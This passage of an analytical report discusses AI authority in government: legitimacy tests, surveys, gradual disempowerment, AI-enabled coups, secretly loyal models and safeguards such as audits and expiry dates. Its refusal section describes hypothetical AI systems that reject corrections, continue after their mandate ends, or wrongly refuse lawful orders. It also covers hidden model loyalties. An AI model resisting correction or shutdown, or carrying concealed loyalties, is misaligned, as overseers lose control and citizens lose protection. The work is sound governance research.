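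Several checks add little protection if they fail together, just as several advisers add little if they make the same errors. For example, three checks might each miss a serious abuse 20% of the time. All three would miss it less than 1% of the time if they failed independently, but 20% of the time if they always failed together.

Some checks require less understanding of the system than others. A mandate can expire automatically, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault, and people can limit a system's budget or its access to machinery without following its reasoning. Rost calls sanctions the most tractable part of accountability, provided that the system cannot evade them. But when the mandate expires, parliament has to decide whether to renew it, which requires knowing how well the system has done. Procedures borrowed from administrative law have the same problem.

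### Whether the tests decide the result in advance

Rost takes his tests from democratic and republican theory, which assumes that people should be able to understand and contest their government. A system that exceeds all human understanding may therefore be bound to fail the tests. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results, whereas rigged tests would fail every institution. He adds that the failures are informative because they reveal an assumption the theories never stated.

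The mixed results show that the tests can tell one human institution from another. They do not fully answer the objection, because Rost defines a capability gap as "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate a system well enough to sustain the usual safeguards. Those safeguards therefore weaken under a radical gap by definition. The analysis leaves open the empirical question of whether any real AI system will create such a gap, and on which subjects.

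Rost also considers a proposal inadequate if it fails any one of the six tests, while acknowledging that existing institutions do not pass all six perfectly. A citizen deciding whether to accept an AI authority would need to compare it with the government she has. If that government were corrupt and its courts did not work, an AI authority that failed the test of non-domination might not make her any less free.

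Rost's more valuable finding is that separate safeguards depend on the same human ability. This finding does not follow simply from choosing democratic standards, and it applies to advisers as well as rulers. It gives governments a reason to find out which safeguards would still work if officials could no longer evaluate the AI system's advice.

### Whether a good record could replace understanding

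People routinely trust things they do not understand because those things have worked before. Most airline passengers, for example, could not explain how a wing produces lift. Raz's theory supports the same attitude to government, and Rost considers it the most promising route to legitimacy for AI.

An AI system's record is useful only if people can tell what would have happened without the system. To test one that allocates vaccines, parliament could let it allocate doses in 20 randomly chosen districts and have officials allocate them in another 20, then compare the death rates. Nobody would need to understand how the system worked. Rost therefore goes too far if he means that evaluating an AI's performance always requires an intelligence equal to its own.

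His argument is stronger for larger decisions. A country can't use random assignment to compare two constitutions or two foreign policies. A powerful system could also change the conditions in which people judge it. If the public judged it by recorded deaths, for example, it could advise hospitals to record deaths differently. People would then need a better measure, but the system might be the only one able to determine whether the new measure captured what they cared about.

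A clean record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. A system with a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year would be more likely than not to get through 20 years without one. People who understood how the system worked might spot the danger before a catastrophe happened, which they could not do from its record alone.

A good record can therefore justify authority over decisions that are frequent, measurable and easy to compare with an alternative. Rost similarly suggests restricting an AI authority to areas where people can assess it by its results. But even a perfect record would not satisfy Estlund or Pettit, because it would show only that the system was expert or kind.

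### Several AI systems as checks on one another

Rost analyses a single superintelligence because it is the simplest case, but says that several systems with different objectives might change his verdict, especially on resilience and non-domination. If one system failed, another could take over. A system could also search for mistakes in a rival's proposal and show them to parliament, and people might find it much easier to confirm a specific mistake than to check the whole proposal.

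Separation of powers was designed around people. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on conflict among officials with different perspectives and incentives. America's founders assumed that this conflict would limit concentrated power, but that assumption no longer holds under algorithmic governance. For example, three AI systems might all approve an order that a stubborn human official would have refused to carry out.

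Suppose two of three rival systems predict that closing the ports will save lives, and the third reports an error in their argument. If people can understand the error, the rivalry has helped them. If they cannot, they can only side with the majority or pick the system they like best, and the systems are in effect deciding among themselves. Rivalry would then make the government more resilient without making its reasons any easier for citizens to assess.

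Using several AI systems might also reduce domination without ending it. A tenant is safer when two landlords must agree before either can evict her, but she has no protection if they make a deal. By Pettit's standard, the people subject to the systems must control them. Having several systems would help meet that standard only if citizens could use the systems' disagreements to overrule them, for example through a law that suspended any order they disagreed on until parliament voted.

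### Public support for AI in government

An AI government could be popular and still lack the right to govern, as a well-loved usurper does. Surveys measure whether people accept a government, not whether it has that right. A poll could not settle even Estlund's test of general acceptability, because the test concerns what reasonable people could accept rather than what most people say. Acceptance still matters in practice, because a government that most people reject has to rely more on force.

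The best-known figures come from IE University in Spain. Its 2019 survey of eight countries, *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians*, found that a quarter of Europeans preferred AI to make important decisions about running their country. Two years later, the university reported that 51% of Europeans supported replacing parliamentary seats with algorithms, compared with 31% of people in Britain.

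The later question was milder than the headlines about it. In *Will AI replace policymakers?*, Pérez-Ortiz describes it as asking whether to reduce the number of members of parliament and give those seats to an algorithm that would use people's data to maximise their interests. The proposal kept some human members and presented the algorithm as working for the respondent. The 2019 question was different, so the two results do not show that support doubled.

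Averages also hid disagreement between countries. According to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021), majorities opposed the idea in the United Kingdom (69%), the Netherlands (56%) and Germany (54%). The survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries. With about 250 people per country, the margin of error is about six percentage points, so the German result could reflect an even split. All these answers predate today's chatbots, so they are mainly of historical interest.

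Since 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, has asked about AI and government in international surveys called Global Dialogues. According to CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, each round that year had about 1,000 participants. CIP's *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than those representatives. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, reports that 36.9% distrusted AI companies but only 15.5% distrusted chatbots. The companies train the chatbots and can change them, so people who trust a chatbot depend on the company that makes it, even if they distrust that company.

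CIP's ninth round surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries and asked in more detail what role they wanted AI to have. 36.6% again thought AI could decide better than their representatives. But only 3.7% most wanted an AI to make their community's decisions for them, while 49.7% most wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. So most of those who thought AI could decide better did not want it to decide. Asked to assume that AI was more accurate than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. Many participants evidently share Estlund's view that being right does not give someone the authority to rule.

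Only 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, which suggests that people mostly wanted a say themselves and were not simply rejecting AI. Community decisions are also closer to people's daily lives than national budgets or foreign policy, which they may be more willing to leave to someone else.

CIP says the survey is not representative of any country. It recruited participants online, and 67% were under 35. If young people who use the internet a lot are friendlier to AI than other people are, the whole population might give AI even less power. A future survey could test this by asking a representative sample to choose between a human government that makes more mistakes and an AI government that makes fewer but voters cannot remove.

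## Losing power to AI systems or to those who control them

Voters may never face that choice openly, because the public could lose control of government without being asked. Officials might rely on AI systems for so many decisions that human influence fades without anyone intending it. Or the systems might do exactly what a president, a general or the head of the company that built them orders. In the vaccine example, the ministry might lose the ability to question the system's allocation, or a minister might quietly have the system favour districts that vote for her party.

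People can rely on AI without losing power to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. By that standard, a country that lets AI run its hospitals keeps its power as long as it could still change the arrangement. People could also lose power while remaining prosperous, so rising living standards would not show that they were still in charge.

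### Why governments have needed their people

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues described a process they called gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose their influence over institutions through many small handovers to AI, each of which seems sensible at the time. Their argument starts from the reasons governments have to serve their people. These include elections and laws, but governments have also needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and follow rules. A government that let its workers die of disease would soon have less money and a weaker army.

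This has some historical support. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that the industrial revolution brought the threat of socialist revolution, and that all advanced economies built welfare states to prevent it.

AI could remove part of this motive. Suppose a vaccination programme costs €100 million and keeps enough people at work to bring in €150 million in tax. Even a government that cared only about money would pay for it. If AI later does most of the work and tax from wages falls by four fifths, the same programme brings in only €30 million. The government will then pay for the programme only if it cares about its citizens or fears losing their votes.

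*Position*, a preprint that argues for taxes on the use of AI, compares a government funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia. The Saudi case suggests instead that a government with oil money can provide for its citizens while giving them little say in how they are governed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. The contrast between Norway and Saudi Arabia fits the preprint's advice to tax AI early, before governments lose their incentive to do so.

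Votes might protect people even if their work no longer did. Rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working but still vote. Anyone making the argument therefore also has to explain why elections would stop protecting people.

### How the losses could reinforce one another

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and then criticises the argument that people would lose influence in several areas at once. In the economy, AI would replace workers and take over decisions. In culture, it would produce more of what people read and watch, and may exploit their weaknesses to manipulate them. In politics, it would run an efficient bureaucracy that citizens have no effective way to influence.

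When people lose economic, cultural or political influence to AI, each loss makes the others harder to resist. People who earn less have less money to support a newspaper or a political campaign. If AI systems write most of the news, voters may come to think that handing over more decisions is normal. A government that depends less on workers has less reason to protect their wages, which weakens workers further.

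People could lose power to AI systems without any system being hostile. A hospital might let software schedule its operations because this shortens waiting lists, and a neighbouring hospital might then have to do the same or lose patients. Even if every system did what its owner wanted, the combined result could be a society that nobody chose.

People could begin to lose power while they still work alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Such teams might win because they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. An official on one of these teams could then put her name to a policy that she would not have written herself.

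Defenders of the argument also expect AI systems in government to serve institutions more than the people who nominally run them. They compare those people to the British king. Officials still collect taxes in his name, but he has no say in how the money is spent. Critics reply that Charles I lost power and was executed after a civil war, so the comparison, if it holds, suggests that people would fight before they became figureheads.

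### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička makes a similar objection in more detail, arguing that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and treat people as onlookers. New technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects some people to depend on the AI industry and defend it, and others who lose jobs or independence to organise against it.

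He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's protections for workers might soften the effects of job losses, while China's government could control both the technology and public discussion of it. He therefore thinks a single worldwide slide towards disempowerment is unlikely.

These are good reasons to doubt that the process is inevitable, but they do not show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and employers would no longer need them once AI could do all their work. People would therefore have the most leverage early, when the danger is least obvious. Open conflict might not restore public control either, since the winners could use AI to rule everyone else.

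Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, is sceptical for other reasons. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he guesses that such outcomes are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He asks why people could not deal with the problems as they emerged. He also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake.

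His case is strongest if AI advisers tell leaders honestly where a series of handovers is leading. But leaders might see the danger and still go ahead, because a country or company that held back alone would fall behind. Some might even accept wealth and power for their own lifetimes in return for letting AI take over afterwards. The factor of ten is a guess that no existing measurements could confirm.

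Davidson also thinks democracies may need AI deep inside their institutions to keep up with events. He told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that if events moved ten times faster, a decision that took a day would in effect take ten days. AI systems might negotiate an arms agreement between two countries in a day by exploring thousands of possible deals, leaving the final decision to human leaders. But leaders with a day to approve a treaty could hardly examine the deals the systems had rejected. They would experience gradual disempowerment as formal control over an outcome that the systems had largely determined.

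### Seizing power without human helpers

The other danger is a coup, which does not depend on any drift. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could allow a few people, or even one, to take over a country. The paper is about systems that could replace officials and soldiers and are much more capable than those of 2025. Aligning such systems would not prevent a coup, because they might be aligned with the person staging it.

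At present even a dictator needs people to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. As Davidson told Gultasli, soldiers are obliged to reject illegal commands, and officials can question or delay a doubtful instruction. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials to cooperate, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, all 20 will obey only about 12% of the time. Real officials influence one another, so they might all obey more often. But if 20 copies of one AI model replace them, the order will probably succeed whenever that model obeys.

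A leader might demand such obedience openly. Forethought imagines an army that rushes to buy combat robots because a rival is threatening war. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will obey an illegal order. A president could also replace the staff of an electoral commission with AI systems that put his instructions first.

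Hidden loyalty would be harder to stop. A company's chief executive could tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successors, and ministries and armies could eventually buy one of them. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Forethought considers this deception basic and easy to discover. Secretly changing a leading model this way would also take a lot of technical work, which other employees would probably notice unless AI did all of it.

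A small group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI to itself. Davidson told Gultasli that Anthropic had reportedly limited access to its Claude Mythos model because it was so good at hacking. This keeps dangerous tools away from criminals, but it leaves only a few executives and officials with access to them. When capabilities are too dangerous to release, Forethought proposes sharing them with auditors, several branches of government and many of the developer's own staff.

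Someone might be able to stage a coup without robots. Forethought points out that if military officers relied on one AI system for strategic advice, whoever controlled it could have every copy advise them to support the coup at the same moment. Each officer might think the others had reached the same conclusion independently. A government that used one AI adviser for its whole cabinet would be exposed to the same manipulation.

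All of this is conjecture about future systems, although a long historical record supports the claim that rulers need helpers. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when those troops could stop others from intervening. A plotter might therefore need to control only a small part of an automated army.

### Companies that governments cannot do without

Private companies could also gain power over a government without staging a coup. This is called capture, and it happens when a private or factional interest controls a public institution or the AI it relies on. Albania faces a small version of this risk, since prosecutors suspect leaders of the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders.

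Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how it might happen on a much larger scale. He calls this scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Governments that want economic growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb much of the economy, including energy and transport, and then become partners of the security services. Eventually they can punish a country by cutting off its access to AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. For instance, a company might threaten to stop allocating vaccines during an epidemic unless parliament dropped a tax.

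Carvalho then considers what happens when the rich no longer need other people's work. They would have a reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to fund a basic income. Democratic institutions would weaken because they depend partly on social classes needing each other. People who expected to lose to AI might stop learning difficult skills, and the young would have fewer successful people to imitate. Human productivity could collapse, so Carvalho thinks there might be no AI-driven boom.

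Carvalho acknowledges that the danger from concentrated ownership depends on whether cheaper rivals can catch up with the leading companies, so he regards competition policy as a critical tool. But competition would do less about his other concerns. A hundred small AI companies could replace workers as thoroughly as two large ones, and their owners would have just as little need for those workers. He also treats elites as too uniform, because rich people disagree about politics and some would defend public services even against their own interests.

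A government could also become dependent on companies whose AI proved inadequate. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that businesses expect AI to improve steadily enough to replace workers, although developers may run short of high-quality human-written text to train it on. A ministry that dismissed its analysts because AI was forecast to replace them might find the promised system late or poor. It would then have to accept whatever terms the few remaining suppliers offered.

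### When an AI system should refuse an order

Firm human control over AI is the obvious remedy for drift, but it gives more power to whoever has that control. An AI that can refuse orders limits that person's power, but it might also refuse to let anyone correct it.

| Situation | AI that obeys every order | AI that may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Officials correct a faulty vaccine allocation | Accepts the correction | Might reject the correction as harmful |
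| Parliament ends the system's mandate | Stops | Might carry on because it thinks stopping would cost lives |
| A minister orders it to withhold doses from opposition districts | Withholds them | Might decline |
| A president orders armed robots to close parliament | Closes it | Might decline |

Human refusal has sometimes mattered a great deal. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report a false alarm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether AI systems that control dangerous weapons could leave room for this kind of human disobedience. It suggests that countries might be wise to insist that their adversaries keep people in control too.

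Davidson concludes that if AI replaces officials, it must not obey every instruction. But even an accurate system would often refuse wrongly. Suppose a ministry gives its system 10,000 instructions a year, of which two are unlawful. If the system refuses 99% of unlawful instructions and mistakenly refuses 1% of lawful ones, it will refuse about 102, of which only two will be unlawful. Officials would soon get used to overriding it. But a judge could review 102 refusals a year, so the system could suspend a doubtful instruction until the judge had ruled on it.

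Much of the conflict disappears if the system may decline to act but never resists people who stop or correct it. Such a system would refuse to withhold vaccine from opposition districts, but it would still stop when parliament ended its mandate. But a minister could switch it off and install one that obeyed her. The law could therefore let a minister, a court or a parliamentary committee suspend the system alone, while requiring the agreement of all three to change its instructions or replace it.

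This arrangement would still need people who could take over the system's work. If nobody else could deliver vaccines, a system that declined an order would halt deliveries, and officials would have little choice but to withdraw the order or install a more obedient model. Forethought goes further and proposes that AI systems alert independent bodies when someone asks for help with a coup. This could expose a plot early, but false alarms might do serious damage during a political crisis.

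### Safeguards for taking power back

Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. It still expects safeguards to help, because a leader could not remove some of them alone, other powerful people could resist the removal of the rest, and many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy opportunity.

One of its main proposals is that AI systems should follow the law. This would work best when the law is clear. A vaccine system could easily recognise that withholding doses from opposition districts breaks the rule guaranteeing every region 80% of its share. The right response would be less clear if the president suspended that rule by emergency decree and lawyers disagreed about whether he could. The system might keep to the old rule until a court decided, but in an epidemic people could die during the delay. A leader who controlled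 parliament could also change the law first. And following the law would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because every handover of power might be legal.

Publishing the instructions that shape a model would help reveal open loyalty. Journalists could object if a ministry's system put the president above the courts, and they could have noticed the instruction that slanted explanations of X posts about abortion. Hidden loyalty would not appear in any published document, so Forethought also wants independent auditors to examine the model, its training data and its training code. Developers could record a digital fingerprint of the finished model, which would let a ministry confirm that it was running the version the auditors had examined but would not reveal anything they had missed.

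Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one company or plotter to control everything, but the benefit depends on how the systems share authority. Suppose each of three suppliers' systems independently has a 5% chance of having a hidden loyalty. If abuse requires two of the three systems to agree, the risk falls from 5% with a single supplier to about 0.7%. But if each system runs a third of the country's deliveries and any one of them could do serious harm alone, the risk rises to about 14%. A government should therefore require agreement between systems for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending armed robots into the capital.

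With an expiry date, an AI system's supporters have to win a vote to keep it in power, instead of the public having to organise a majority to remove it. This could interrupt both gradual drift and the kind of expansion after a crisis that Rost describes. It would be more secure if the vaccine depots stopped accepting the system's orders on that date without a minister having to cancel them. However, a leader who had already captured parliament could renew the mandate, and even an honest parliament would have to renew it if no one else could do the work.

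Expiry dates therefore depend on keeping people who can run the service. If a ministry has 40 people who know how to allocate vaccine, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year without being replaced, only about 14 will be left after ten years. Replacing them will be harder if young people stop training as analysts, as Carvalho fears. The ministry might have to pay for their education and give them real cases to work on. The human service could be slower and less accurate than the AI, as long as it was good enough to use while people repaired or replaced the AI.

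These staff would also restore some of the protection that comes from needing many people's cooperation. They could notice an allocation that made no sense, keep vaccine moving if a supplier threatened to withdraw, and refuse to help if a minister tried to punish opposition districts. But they would cost money every year and seem unnecessary in most years, so a finance minister would be tempted to cut them. Parliament could prevent this by renewing the AI system's mandate only if the staff had spent their yearly week running the allocation by hand.
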